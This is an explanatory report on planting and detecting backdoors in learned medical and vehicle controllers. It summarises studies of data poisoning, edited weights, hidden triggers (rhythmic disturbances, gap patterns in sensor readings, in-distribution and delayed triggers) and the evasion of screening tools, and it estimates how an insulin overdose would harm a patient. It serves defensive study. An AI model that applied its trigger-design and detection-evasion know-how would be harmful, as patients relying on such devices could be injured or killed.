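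The attacker makes small changes to recorded commands and measurements so that the tuning procedure produces a controller with a high peak gain. To avoid notice, the attacker limits the size of each change, alters only some of the records and rejects any change that would make the system unstable. In one lane-keeping test, changing 10% of the data points by no more than a thousandth of the largest value in the dataset raised the peak gain from 0 to 7.96 decibels, so the system amplified the worst disturbance by a factor of about 2.5. Burbano and colleagues suggest that an attacker could tamper with the recorders in test vehicles or corrupt an outside supplier's files.

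The attacker triggers the backdoor by creating a disturbance at the chosen frequency. In the distance-keeping tests in a driving simulator, the victim followed an ordinary car, which followed the attacker's car. The attacker sped up and slowed down rhythmically, in one example with a cycle of about 11 seconds. The ordinary car copied the movement, and the victim over-responded and collided with the ordinary car while the attacker drove on.

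The attack caused a crash in 100% of runs with the stronger manoeuvres, which had peak accelerations from 3.5 to 5 metres per second squared. With gentler ones, it caused a crash in 33% of runs against the PID controller and 78% against the LQR. Clean controllers never crashed in either case. Moderate random errors in the manoeuvre did not change the number of crashes, so the attacker's timing did not have to be exact.

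In the lane-keeping tests, patches on the road made the car's estimate of its position swing from side to side. Burbano and colleagues set the disturbance just strong enough for a car with a clean controller to touch the lane marking. About 1.3 metres of the car, or 62% of its width, crossed into the next lane with the poisoned PID controller, compared with 43% with the poisoned LQR.

The distance-keeping attack was repeated with two small robotic cars. The poisoned controller crashed in half the runs when the leading robot varied its speed by 0.25 metres per second, and in every run when it varied by 0.5 or more. The clean controller did not crash. There were only three runs for each condition, but the result shows the effect doesn't depend on a quirk of the simulator.

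#### Why the search tool found so little

Burbano and colleagues also tried to find the backdoor with Acero, a falsification tool that searches for situations in which a system fails. Acero controlled the leading car for more than 15 hours per controller. It found one crash in 30 runs against the poisoned PID controller and none in 30 against the LQR.

This result is less alarming than it sounds. At each step, Acero chose the throttle or brake setting that brought the cars closest to a collision at that moment, but the attack has to widen the gap before closing it quickly. A search that looked further ahead might have done better. An engineer could also have found the peak by measuring either controller's response at each frequency, which is a standard technique for systems this simple.

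#### Two defences

One defence is regularisation, which penalises large values during tuning so that small changes in the data have less influence. Burbano and colleagues tried a range of penalties and reported the lowest peak gain they could reach. The multiples in brackets are converted from their decibel figures.

| Poisoned controller | Peak gain without the penalty | Peak gain with the penalty |
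|---|---|---|
| Distance keeping, PID | 3.3 dB (1.5×) | 0.93 dB (1.1×) |
| Distance keeping, LQR | 14.31 dB (5.2×) | 14.31 dB (5.2×) |
| Lane keeping, PID | 7.96 dB (2.5×) | 3.67 dB (1.5×) |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 5.44 dB (1.9×) | 0 dB (1×) |

The penalty failed completely for one controller, an LQR. In a PID controller the penalty acts directly on the three constants, but in this method of designing an LQR it acts on intermediate quantities, so the final numbers can still produce a sharp peak. A very heavy penalty also pushes the PID constants towards zero, and the controller stops responding. An insulin controller tuned that way would leave high glucose uncorrected.

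The other defence, robust optimisation, treats the tuning data as suspect from the start. It looks for the LQR that performs best on the data, subject to the condition that

peak gain < γ for every possible change to the data of size ε or less,

where the designer chooses both γ and ε. There are infinitely many possible changes, but a theorem from control theory reduces the condition to a single one that a computer can check. In the distance-keeping test, the protected controller's frequency response stayed very close to that of a clean one even after poisoning. The guarantee covers only changes no larger than ε, so a designer who underestimates the attacker loses it. It also applies to the LQR and not to PID, the type that some marketed insulin systems use.

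### What slow insulin would change

Burbano and colleagues believe the attack extends to any conventional controller tuned from data, but they tested it only on vehicles. The claims about insulin below are therefore inferences from how the control loop works.

Insulin acts too slowly for a trigger that lasts seconds. A sensor that reports every five minutes cannot register a rhythm faster than one cycle every ten minutes, and insulin's effect takes one to two hours to peak. If glucose readings rose and fell every 20 minutes, at least three cycles would pass before a dose peaked, and the effects of successive doses would blur together. Each cycle of a usable rhythm would probably have to last hours, so the attacker would need to keep it going for much of a day. During that time, the user could see the readings, respond to alarms and eat something sweet.

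The attack would also be harder to hide in an insulin pump than in a car. Traffic rarely speeds up and slows down in a steady 11-second rhythm, so a car can have a weakness at that frequency without anyone noticing. Meals, exercise and sleep already make glucose rise and fall over several hours, so a controller that over-responded to such rhythms would probably perform badly in an ordinary simulated trial. Patients also differ from one another much more than cars of the same model, so a frequency that caused large swings in one person might have little effect in another.

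Delay makes any feedback loop easier to destabilise. A controller that responds too strongly to a high reading can give several doses before the first has had its full effect. It gives too much insulin as glucose rises, and can only stop dosing when glucose falls. Suppose glucose would otherwise swing between 100 and 140 mg/dL. If the loop amplified that swing 2.5 times, glucose would range from 70 to 170. At 5.2 times, it would drop to 16, which is potentially fatal. This arithmetic is crude because it ignores that a dose can't be negative, which could make the lows more or less severe.

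Slow dynamics seem to make this attack less practical in a pump than in a car. But an attacker who cared less about secrecy could still poison the tuning data and shift the constants enough to give poor treatment.

### Finished weights, conversion and updates

Once training ends, a neural controller is a file of numbers called weights, and an attacker who can edit the file can add a backdoor. Vyas and colleagues demonstrated this with a second attack, InfrectroRL, which changes one artificial neuron in each layer. The neuron in the first layer responds only to the trigger, and the others pass its signal on until it determines the controller's action. The attack takes minutes on a graphics processor and needs no training or test data.

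On the same six Atari games, the altered agents took the attacker's action on 99% to 100% of the steps where the trigger appeared. Without the trigger, they performed 85% to 100% as well as a clean agent. Vyas and colleagues imagine an attacker who downloads a public model, alters it and uploads it again under a similar name. A manufacturer that trains its own model avoids that risk, but an employee or intruder could still replace the model file before it goes into the device.

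The very small networks in insulin trials might be harder to alter without anyone noticing, though no one has tested this on a dosing network. The attack takes over neurons that had other uses, and Vyas and colleagues show mathematically that the more those neurons mattered, the more the network's normal behaviour changes. In an 11 Kb network, each neuron probably matters a good deal.

Engineers often have to convert a large model before it can run on a small processor, for example by rounding its weights to fewer digits, which is called quantisation. The converted model is no longer exactly the one the developers tested. An attacker could tamper with the conversion software or swap the output file. Conceivably, an attacker could also prepare weights that behave normally until rounding changes them. Researchers have studied this stage, though not for medical controllers. Huynh and colleagues,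 for example, presented a backdoor attack involving quantisation at a computer-vision conference in 2024. The obvious precaution is to repeat the tests on the converted model in the device itself.

A backdoor can also enter by any of these routes when the model is updated after the device is on sale. A new version may involve new patient data, a newer library and another conversion. Digital signatures can show that an update came from the manufacturer, but not that the model was free of backdoors when it was signed.

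### Adaptation to one patient

Someone who could falsify a person's glucose readings for days might cause a controller that keeps adapting to its user, such as CamAPS FX, to overestimate how much insulin the person needs. This would be poisoning but hardly a backdoor, because the controller would give too much insulin all the time, not only when triggered. Limiting how far the settings can move would prevent much of the damage.

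Adapting a model to its user's clean data may not remove a backdoor planted earlier. Riaño and colleagues found that moderate retraining of world models on clean data could leave the triggered failure intact, while retraining aggressive enough to remove it also badly damaged normal control. The small weekly adjustments that a pump makes for its user are likely to be gentler than either kind of retraining.

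### How many poisoned samples are enough?

Abtahi and colleagues state that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model, regardless of the size of its training set. If that held for dosing controllers, collecting more data would not protect them. The researchers ran no attacks themselves, so their claim depends on the experiments they cite.

Their evidence table gives 100 to 500 samples for language models and for image classifiers, mostly from standard laboratory benchmarks with some medical images. For reinforcement learning it gives 150 to 300 samples, with success rates of 65% to 80%, and labels the application "workflow optimization and scheduling". That row cites *SleeperNets*, whose tasks were navigation, games, driving and trading. *SleeperNets* reports its poison as a share of the data, below 0.05%, which can't be converted to a count without the length of the training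 run. In a run of 10 million steps, 0.05% would be 5,000 steps. The row on vision transformers, a type of image network introduced in 2020, cites a paper from 2018, although a footnote points to further references.

The claim that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples whatever the size of the dataset rests mainly on a 2025 preprint on language models, *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples*. The reason may be that clean samples don't contain the trigger, so they never contradict what the model has learned about it, however many there are. Abtahi and colleagues instead explain the result by repetition. Training usually passes over the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures. But the clean samples are repeated just as often, so repetition alone can't explain why adding more of them wouldn't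 weaken the backdoor.

That explanation could apply to a neural dosing controller, but it doesn't fit BADControl, where every record, clean or poisoned, influences the same three constants of a PID controller. Adding clean records should therefore weaken the attack. In a lane-keeping test with an LQR and smaller changes to the data, poisoning 10% of the points gave a peak gain of 1.03 decibels, while poisoning half gave 9.43 decibels. This result is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, because the dataset stayed the same size, so the number of poisoned points rose along with their share.

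A sample for an image classifier is one image, but it is also unclear what would count as a sample for an insulin controller. If it were a single glucose reading, an attacker could easily falsify 250 of them, since they would cover less than 21 hours of one person's data. If it were a day of treatment, the attacker would need 250 days of convincing false records.

No row in the evidence table involves a dosing controller, and neither does any of the eight attack scenarios that Abtahi and colleagues construct. Their figure is a good reason not to rely on a large dataset for safety, but it isn't an estimate of how much poisoned data an attacker would need to backdoor an insulin controller.

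### The routes compared

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Strongest evidence | Shown in a medical controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records or recorded doses | Ability to add or edit training records | Kalra et al. poisoned demonstrations for imitation learning; Gong and colleagues poisoned logs for offline reinforcement learning | No |
| Observations or rewards during training | Control over part of the training process | Huang and colleagues made a real robot obey the trigger in 83.5% of trials | No |
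| Simulator | Ability to write or alter the simulator | Rathbun and colleagues caused a crash with a real robot | No |
| Training library | Ability to alter a shared component | Vyas and colleagues achieved 23% to 100% success on six Atari games | No |
| Pretrained world model | Control of the model before release | Riaño and colleagues took over up to 100% of triggered steps in simulation | No |
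| Tuning data for a conventional controller | Ability to alter some records, plus a model of the system's behaviour | Burbano and colleagues caused crashes in every run with stronger manoeuvres, in simulation and with small robots | No |
| Finished weights | Access to the file before installation | Vyas and colleagues achieved 99% to 100% success on six Atari games | No |
| Conversion for a small processor | Control of the conversion software or its output | A 2024 computer-vision attack involving quantisation | No |
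| Update | Access to the manufacturer's build or update system | Inference from the attacks on libraries and finished weights | No |
| Adaptation to one patient | Ability to falsify that person's readings over time | Inference from the attack on tuning data | No |

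## What could trigger a backdoor, and what would happen to the patient?

A learned controller can respond only to its inputs, so a trigger must be a pattern in those inputs. An insulin controller receives glucose readings, past doses and settings, and may also receive meal announcements or the time of day. Many pacemakers use the signal from the leads and also a motion sensor, which lets them raise the pacing rate during exercise.

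The table groups possible triggers by where they arise. Its entries are inferred from how the devices work, because the published experiments with triggers used other kinds of model.

| Trigger | Who could produce it | Could it occur by chance? | Would the device's logs show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a reading | Someone who can forge sensor messages, or the patient's own body | Often for one value, rarely for a long exact run | Yes, but it may look like ordinary data |
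| Shape of a sequence | Someone who can forge or disturb the signal for long enough, or the body | Depends on how unusual the shape is | Usually in an insulin log; in a heart implant, only if it saved that stretch of signal |
| Missing readings | Someone who can block the radio link, the user, or a failing sensor | Yes, because gaps are common | Yes, as gaps, but often without the cause |
| Meal, exercise or other physical event | The patient, or someone who influences the patient's routine | Yes | Only through its effects, unless the user entered it |
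| Date or device state | Nobody, if the device reaches it by itself; otherwise someone who can change its clock or settings | A date always arrives; other states vary | Yes, if the log records the time and the state |

### Values and sequences

Many medical measurements change constantly, so an attacker can hide a trigger in them. *SoK* (2024), a study of security risks in healthcare AI, tested this on models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die. The trigger was a small random change to several measurements. The researchers altered only those that can plausibly vary, such as blood pressure, because a change in a patient's height during a hospital stay would attract attention. When they poisoned 1% of the training data, the trigger produced the attacker's prediction 94% of the time in a logistic regression model, a simple statistical classifier.

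A single glucose value would make a poor trigger because it would come up by chance too often. A longer sequence is much rarer. Suppose one reading in 100 matches the trigger's first value, and each later reading has ten plausible values. A specified sequence of four readings would then occur once in 100,000 decisions, which is still often if thousands of people use the controller. A sequence of twelve, which is an hour of data, would occur about once in 9,500 years among 10,000 users. Accidental activation could be more frequent than this because a model may also respond to near matches.

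A trigger can also depend on how successive observations relate to each other, so that no single observation contains the whole trigger. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that used such a trigger against a program that schedules cloud computing jobs. The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on average, and the attackers could control how long its effect lasted.

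That control over duration would matter in an insulin pump. For the hypothetical patient with a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, a command for 10 units an hour would deliver about 0.8 units in five minutes and lower glucose by about 42 mg/dL. Over an hour, it would deliver 10 units, a potentially fatal dose. With such a backdoor, an attacker could start the overdose by briefly forging readings, then let genuine readings resume. Without one, the attacker would usually have to keep forging readings throughout the overdose. BADControl's rhythmic disturbance also had to continue while the car over-responded.

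A backdoor can take effect some time after its trigger appears. *TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on defending forecasting models, describes an attack called TBDA that introduces a delay between the trigger and the false forecast. If an insulin system used a neural forecaster, an investigator who examined only the readings just before a bad dose could miss a trigger that came earlier.

*SoK* provides the closest evidence for the heart, from an attack on a neural network that classifies electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The experiment used 8,528 recordings from a public competition. The trigger was a short, smooth wave added to 2% of the recording, or 0.6 seconds of a 30-second trace. With 5% of the training recordings poisoned, the network gave 97.67% of triggered recordings the attacker's label, atrial fibrillation, while its accuracy on clean recordings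 fell only from 85.08% to 83.05%. With 1% poisoned, the same short trigger never worked.

This attack would be harder on an implant. The researchers assumed an attacker who could alter stored recordings, for instance with a computer virus, but an implant reads its signal directly from the heart. The attacker would have to make the wave appear in that signal, perhaps through electrical interference. The chosen label would cause false alarms, and *SoK* did not test the more dangerous error for a defibrillator, labeling a lethal rhythm as harmless.

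A trigger can look different each time. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) uses a neural network to generate triggers that adjust to changing motion-sensor data, such as recordings of how a person walks. If someone adapted this method to a pacemaker's motion sensor, a reviewer could not find the trigger by searching the log for one repeated pattern.

### Missing readings

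Missing data can also be a trigger. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The patient records came from a public database, and each patient's data formed a grid of 48 hours by 17 measurements. Staff cannot record everything in an emergency, and in data of this kind an average of 57% of the cells are empty.

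Before training, software fills each empty cell with the patient's previous value or a standard one. It can also give the model a second grid, called a mask, which marks each cell as measured or filled in. The mask improves the model's predictions, but Joe and colleagues used one particular mask as the trigger. They changed which cells were missing in some training records and reversed those records' outcome labels, so the model learned to associate the pattern with the wrong answer. Random gaps would have looked suspicious, so they trained a neural network on genuine masks and used it to generate realistic ones.

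They tested four types of model and repeated each experiment ten times:

- With 0.4% of the training data poisoned, the trigger succeeded 98% of the time in the simplest model. An earlier attack that altered values needed 3% poisoning to achieve the same rate.
- With 2% poisoned, the trigger lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 0.45. This is a measure of how well a model identifies the patients who die, with 1 as a perfect score.
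- On clean records, the same measure fell by about 0.01 on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to expose the attack.

The researchers could also aim the attack mainly at patients who weighed more than 80 kg, by training the model to ignore the trigger in lighter patients. The attack's main limitation is that it relies on the mask. Joe and colleagues acknowledge that a model that does not learn from masks would struggle to learn the trigger.

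They did not test glucose monitors, so applying their result to insulin is an inference. But glucose data also have gaps, since Niu and Lam list signal dropouts and early sensor failure among the ordinary faults of insulin systems. A dosing network might receive a flag for each missing reading, or the time since the last actual reading. Even if it received neither, a run of identical filled-in values could reveal the gap.

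Encryption prevents an attacker from reading or forging a message, but it can't ensure that the message arrives. Someone near the patient might therefore create gaps in the glucose readings by interfering with the radio link. To trigger a backdoor this way, they would need to control the timing of the gaps, and other faults could disturb the pattern.

Such a trigger could easily occur by accident. If each reading had an independent 5% chance of going missing, a specified pattern of four gaps in an hour's 12 readings would have a probability of about 4 in a million and would occur about 12 times a day among 10,000 users. Real gaps tend to cluster, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. A log would show the gaps, but an investigator might reasonably blame a poor connection for both the gaps and the bad dose.

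### Meals, exercise and dates

A patient's ordinary behaviour could trigger a backdoor, since a meal or a run changes the readings without anyone forging them. The nearest experimental analogue is *BACKDOORL* (2021), which planted backdoors in agents that play competitive games. The agent normally tried to win, but a particular series of moves by its opponent made it try to lose as quickly as possible. In an insulin loop, the patient's behaviour would take the place of the opponent's moves. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) notes that such a trigger can escape standard evaluation because the backdoor stays dormant until the right sequence of actions occurs.

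A filter for abnormal inputs might not stop a trigger built from patterns in the data a model normally sees. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) demonstrated such triggers in three common test environments. For an insulin pump, a comparable trigger might be an unusual combination of a meal and exercise. Each reading would be genuine and look normal on its own.

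This concealment leaves the attacker with less control. A common event would probably expose the backdoor during a trial, while a rare one might never happen to the intended victim. Physical events therefore seem better suited to harming some users of a product than to targeting one person, unless the attacker can influence that person's routine. Investigators might not be able to determine what happened from the device's log, because it records a meal only if the user announces it. Otherwise, they have to infer the meal from the rise in glucose.

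A date could trigger a backdoor in every device at once, with no attacker nearby. If many devices failed at the same moment, their logs would make the trigger much easier to recognise than one that affected a single patient. A date could only work as a trigger if the model received it as an input. Time of day is clinically useful because insulin needs vary over 24 hours, but the calendar date has little clinical use. Leaving out inputs that the controller doesn't need is an easy way to remove possible triggers. The same applies to device states such as battery level or the number of days since the last sensor change.

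### Faulty readings without a backdoor

Learned controllers can fail on unusual readings without any planted trigger. *Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Chang, Krish and Rahmati, Stony Brook University, 2024) examines RL4BG, an insulin controller that uses deep reinforcement learning. The paper models a worst-case sensor failure, which it calls denial of service, and subtler, longer-lasting changes to the readings. Either could come from a natural fault or an attacker. The paper concludes that such controllers may be vulnerable to abnormal inputs in safety-critical use.

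Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2026) updated the study in *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*. They now describe these controllers as vulnerable, where before they said only that they may be, and call for training methods that make them more robust. The chapter summarizes the same work, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

The studies of RL4BG show that a controller without a backdoor can respond badly to the kinds of input that an attacker might choose as a trigger, so a harmful response to a gap in the readings does not prove that there is a backdoor. Because nobody had planted a backdoor in RL4BG, the studies do not show that one could be planted there or that a sensor fault would activate it. Training on faulty readings could make a controller without a backdoor safer, but it might leave a backdoor intact if none of those readings contained the trigger.

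Learned insulin controllers are meant to respond to subtle patterns, which is part of the difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) proposed learned control partly because a network might detect meals that the user had not announced. A false rise in the readings can look like a meal to such a controller. It can also look like a meal to an attack monitor, as Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues found in *Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor* when they tried to distinguish forged readings from large unannounced meals.

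### Too much insulin

An insulin overdose does its harm over hours, and the pump can respond only by withholding further insulin.

Stopping the pump can prevent a small overdose from becoming dangerous but may not be enough after a large one. Suppose the hypothetical patient goes to sleep with glucose at 140 mg/dL and a backdoor adds 4 units of insulin, enough to lower glucose by 200 mg/dL if the body did not counteract it. When glucose reaches 70 mg/dL, 2.6 units are still active, enough to lower it by another 130 mg/dL. Suspending the basal rate of 0.8 units an hour for one hour would offset less than a third of those units, and only slowly. After an overdose of 2 units, only 0.6 units would still be active at 70 mg/dL, and an hour's suspension could eventually compensate.

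Two accidents reported in *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* show this limit. Two adults had severe hypoglycaemia even though the controller had already suspended their insulin because it predicted low glucose. An hour before each episode, the system had lost its wireless link to the pump. Exercise earlier in the day probably contributed in one case. In the other, the user had probably delivered too much insulin by mistake while changing the infusion set. Both people recovered fully.

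The most direct evidence on timing comes from *Duration of Nocturnal Hypoglycemia Before Seizures* (Buckingham, Wilson and colleagues, 2008), which describes four people who had seizures at night while wearing glucose monitors. In each case, sensor glucose had been low for 2.25 to 4 hours before the seizure. These cases suggest that an early response could often prevent the worst harm, but four cases are too few to establish a safe waiting time, and a faster or deeper fall in glucose might leave less time.

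A patient can also die within a night. *Cardiac implications of hypoglycaemia in patients with diabetes*, a systematic review, reproduces the glucose trace of a patient who died in bed after taking correction doses in the evening. Glucose began to fall steeply just after midnight and dropped below 30 mg/dL shortly after 2 am. The monitor only stored its readings for later analysis, so it could not have warned anyone.

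Low glucose might kill by disturbing the heart. It makes the body release adrenaline and can lower potassium in the blood, and both can make dangerous heart rhythms more likely. However, according to the review, nobody has proven that acute episodes of low glucose cause these deaths. An insulin system's log could also fail to record a dangerous rhythm.

### Too little insulin

People usually have longer to respond when a pump withholds insulin than when it delivers too much. Without enough insulin, the body burns fat and releases acids called ketones, which can build up and lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition. Pump users are at greater risk than people who inject insulin because they usually take no long-acting insulin. According to *Development of insulin and its pharmacology and perioperative use*, a user can disconnect a pump for only about an hour before ketones may start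 to build up. Serious illness typically takes several hours to days to develop.

A backdoor that withheld the hypothetical patient's basal insulin for three hours would leave them 2.4 units short, enough to raise glucose by about 120 mg/dL. A working monitor would show the rise, and the user could inject insulin with a pen. For this reason *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a UK guideline, advises pump users to keep pens for emergencies. It also warns that routine hospital safeguards, such as pharmacy review and scheduled glucose tests, may miss errors in managing a pump. A patient too ill to watch the readings could therefore be at risk even on a ward.

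### Pacing and shocks

Heart devices can leave far less time to prevent harm. Carreon-Rascon et al. (2025) warn that a pacemaker or defibrillator that fails during a cardiac event could cause life-threatening complications. How fast the harm develops depends on the error and on the patient's own heartbeat.

If a pacemaker withholds pulses, many patients' hearts will keep beating, though perhaps too slowly. A patient who depends on the device for every beat can lose consciousness within seconds and die within minutes. Pacing that is much too fast leaves the heart too little time to fill between beats, so blood pressure can drop within seconds or minutes. Moderately fast pacing is easier to survive and may leave time to reach a hospital. A badly timed pulse can also start a dangerous rhythm.

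An unnecessary shock from a defibrillator harms the patient immediately and can start a dangerous rhythm in a heart that was beating safely. If the device does not deliver a needed shock, the patient loses consciousness within seconds and cannot respond to an alarm, and brain damage can begin within minutes.

### When an alarm can help

An alarm can prevent serious harm only if

time to detect the problem + time for someone to respond + time for treatment to work < time until serious harm.

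During the day, this condition can often be met for an insulin overdose, because the monitor reports frequently and taking sugar raises glucose much faster than stopping the pump does. Response time is far less predictable during sleep. In *Relationship between CGM-derived nocturnal hypoglycemia and subjective sleep quality*, nights with clinically significant lows had a median of 150 minutes of low glucose, yet the lows had no effect on how well people said they had slept. The participants' monitors gave no live readings, so the result shows that low glucose itself often fails to wake people. The study did not test alarms, but Buckingham and colleagues warn that patients can sleep through those too.

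Some pumps therefore suspend basal insulin for up to two hours if the user ignores a low-glucose alarm, according to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of treatment in children and adolescents. This reduces the time spent with low glucose, especially at night. A parent or partner who also receives the alarm could bring sugar, which the pump cannot supply.

The alarm also has to stay reliable during the attack. If someone forges normal readings, an alarm that uses the same readings won't go off. Niu and Lam add that an attacker could disable alerts, or set them off so often that users ignore them or turn them off. A backdoor that needs only a brief trigger is less of a problem here, because an independent alarm can respond to the real fall in glucose that follows.

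An alarm and a person with an insulin pen will usually be enough to deal with withheld insulin, but a heart implant has to prevent or correct its own errors, within a few heartbeats for pacing in a patient who depends on it and within seconds for a shock. In a cardiac arrest, a message to a clinic would arrive too late, and survival would depend on a bystander who could start resuscitation and find an external defibrillator.

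## Can inspecting the data or the model reveal a backdoor?

Inspection can reveal some backdoors, but a clean result doesn't show that a model has none. Researchers have built tools that examine the training data, the model's internal numbers or its behaviour in a simulator. They designed the best-known tools for image classifiers, and newer attacks evade several of these. Tools for reinforcement-learning policies come closer to what a pump maker would need, but their developers tested them on games and a simulated phone network, not on insulin dosing or pacing.

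### Screening the training data

Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers. The list from a late layer is the network's internal representation of that input, and inputs that the network treats alike usually have similar representations. A poisoned example has its label because of the trigger, while a clean example with the same label has features that justify it. Their representations may therefore differ, and data screening looks for that difference.

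*Quantization Blindspots* (2025) describes two standard screening methods. Activation clustering works on one label at a time:

1. Train the model on the suspect data.
2. Collect the internal representation of every training example with that label.
3. Split these representations into two clusters by similarity.
4. If one cluster is small and clearly separate, treat its members as possible poison.

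The other method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the representations vary most. If *r* is one example's representation, *r̄* the average and *v* that direction, the example's score is

score = (*v* · (*r* − *r̄*))²

The examples with the highest scores are outliers, and the developer can remove them and retrain.

Both methods can fail even when many training examples are poisoned. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combined them for use on healthcare imaging models and tested them on public benchmarks, including CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs in ten categories. At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, clustering detected none of the poisoned examples, and the spectral method scored 0.545, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

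Clustering probably failed because the detector flags only small clusters. If an attacker moves 10% of a ten-label dataset into one label, the poison makes up about half of that label's examples and is no longer a minority. In the one run where the paper examined requiring both methods to agree, the combination missed more poison than clustering alone, and its flags were no more accurate.

An attacker can also design poisoned data to evade screening. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), poisoned samples may not form a distinct cluster if their triggers differ, and an attacker who knows the screening method can make them produce activations like those of clean data.

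A dosing network is also harder to screen because it outputs doses, so there are no labels to sort the examples by. A developer could group them by dose range, but it is unclear how well that would work. This kind of screening can't be applied to a poisoned PID controller, because its three constants have no internal representations. A manufacturer that buys a finished model may never see the training data. Even when a manufacturer has the data, privacy rules in the US and EU can restrict comparing records across patients and hospitals, as Abtahi and colleagues point out. They estimate that poisoning in healthcare would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, though this figure comes from hypothetical scenarios.

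A much simpler check is possible when the network imitates an existing controller, as in the insulin trials. The developer can run the original algorithm on every training input and compare its dose with the recorded one. A mismatch would reveal an altered dose without any statistics. The check would miss poisoned examples in which the attacker changed only the readings, and changed them so little that the recorded dose was still about right.

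### Reconstructing the trigger

A manufacturer without the training data can examine the model itself. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, needs the model and some clean inputs. For each possible label *k*, it searches for a pattern *δ* and a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces each part of the input. The search requires that

*f*((1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *δ*) = *k* for every clean input *x*,

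and makes the total size of *m* × *δ* as small as possible. After repeating this for every label, the method flags any label that needs an unusually small change.

In an invented example, a heart-rhythm classifier has four labels. Making it output any of three of them requires changing about 40% of a recording, but making it output "harmless" requires changing only 2%. That difference suggests that someone has built a shortcut to "harmless". The comparison would be much weaker evidence in a defibrillator that only chooses between "shock" and "no shock", because each label has only one other to be compared with.

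Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, always works and can be written as a pattern placed over the input. Recent attacks break these assumptions. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) reports that Neural Cleanse could not tell clean models from backdoored ones whose triggers work only some of the time. An unreliable trigger could still be dangerous in an insulin pump, because an attacker can try again and one large overdose may be enough to harm the patient.

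For medical sensors, the closest evidence comes from radio. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) tested a network that identifies types of radio signal, using a trigger that distorts the signal as a faulty amplifier might. Neural Cleanse could not reconstruct the trigger, because the distortion depends on the signal and is not a fixed pattern added to it. Activation clustering also failed, because the distorted signals produced activations much like those of clean ones. A third defence, STRIP, blends each input with others and flags it if the model's output hardly changes, but its detection confidence stayed below 54%. A trigger that stretched or flattened a glucose curve might be similarly hard to detect, although this has not been shown.

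Other methods, such as fine-pruning, look for neurons that stay inactive on clean data, because these may belong to a backdoor. The version in *Quantization Blindspots* flags a model if more than 0.1% of its neurons are inactive. An 11 Kb dosing network almost certainly has fewer than 1,000 neurons, so a single inactive one would flag it. The paper's main argument is that compressing a model breaks backdoor defences, which is another reason to check the converted model itself.

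### What changes for a controller

Trigger reconstruction requires a definition of a wrong output. For a classifier, this is a particular label. For an insulin controller, a large dose may be right or wrong, depending on the patient's state. A search for the smallest change to the readings that produces a large dose would soon return high glucose readings, for which a large dose can be correct. The search needs a more specific target, such as a large dose while glucose is low and falling.

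The search is even harder when a trigger can be a sequence of readings. If each reading has ten plausible values, an hour of glucose data, with one reading every five minutes, has 10¹², or a trillion, possible sequences. The dose that follows a trigger may also look normal, with harm appearing only after several such doses accumulate.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, tackled these problems in two-player games, where simulated robots race, block or wrestle each other. Their target was an agent with a *BACKDOORL* backdoor, which makes it lose when its opponent moves in a certain way. They trained a second agent, the prober, to find such movements:

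1. The target's policy stays fixed, and the prober acts as its opponent for 10 to 40 steps, depending on the game.
2. The prober then stands still for 50 steps while the target carries on.
3. The prober earns a reward if the target falls over or performs unusually badly, so it learns to provoke failures.
4. The whole process repeats with different random starting conditions.

The wait in step 2 allows time for delayed harm to appear, and detection improved as Guo and colleagues lengthened it to 50 time steps. For a pump that issues a command every five minutes, that would be a little over four hours. This is long enough to see most of the effect of a rapid-acting insulin dose, but would often be too short to see ketoacidosis develop after a backdoor withheld insulin.

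For each game, Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents. Over many starting conditions, they identified every backdoored agent and found no triggers in the clean ones. Single runs were much less reliable, and in the hardest cases had an 11.6% chance of finding a trigger with the ant-like robots and 36.6% with the humanoid ones. If runs are independent, a defender would need about 25 of them in the 11.6% case for a 95% chance of success. A full search of 2,500 training rounds took about six hours on a graphics card. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the method can weaken it, but argue that this would also make the backdoor less effective and easier to notice.

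*Plan2Cleanse* replaces the trained prober with a planning method called Monte Carlo tree search. The search tries a few actions, simulates what follows, and explores more of the branches where the target does worst. It needs a simulator but not the model's weights. The developers compared it with PolicyCleanse and random search in the racing games and in a simulated phone network, where the target connects phones to base stations. The table gives the share of runs that found at least one trigger.

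| Test | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-like robots | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid robots | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, trigger works fairly often | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

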